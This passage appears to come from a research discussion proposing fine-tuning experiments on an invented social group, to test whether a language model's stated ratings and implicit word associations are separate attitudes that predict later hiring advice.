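The human experiments on newly created attitudes suggest a design. Researchers could invent a social group, so that the model starts with no opinion, and fine-tune two copies of the model in different ways:

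| Fine-tuning | Direct rating of the group | Word pairing | Later action, if it follows the rating | Later action, if it follows the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories in which members of the group keep appearing in pleasant scenes | Unchanged | More favorable | Unchanged | More favorable |
| Practice in stating a low opinion of the group | Less favorable | Unchanged | Less favorable | Unchanged |

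The entries are hypothetical results that would be needed to support the two-attitude reading. If both kinds of fine-tuning moved both measures together, a single attitude would be the simpler explanation. The experiment also needs to measure a later action, such as the model's advice on which of two applicants to hire. Without that, a double dissociation would show that the two tests respond to different training, but not that either one reveals something that guides the model's behavior.

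This design can't separate stated answers from answer probabilities when both come from the same single-token question, because any training that changes the probabilities also changes the sampled answers. It has to compare different questions, or answers before and after reasoning.

None of the experiments described here includes all of these parts. Zhao and colleagues changed the direct answers without changing the indirect ones, but did not observe a later action. Okcu and colleagues intervened and observed actions, but in a task that did not involve attitudes. Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off, but left open how closely their scores correspond to real applications.

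An experiment requiring fewer resources could start from training runs like those of Zhao and colleagues. Researchers could save the model every 100 steps and look for versions that give identical direct answers but differ in their word pairings, scored by log-odds. If those versions also gave different hiring advice, the indirect measure would be predicting behavior even though the stated answers were the same. The advice task should not involve matching names to a list of words, because its results could then agree with those of the word task just because the tasks were so similar.
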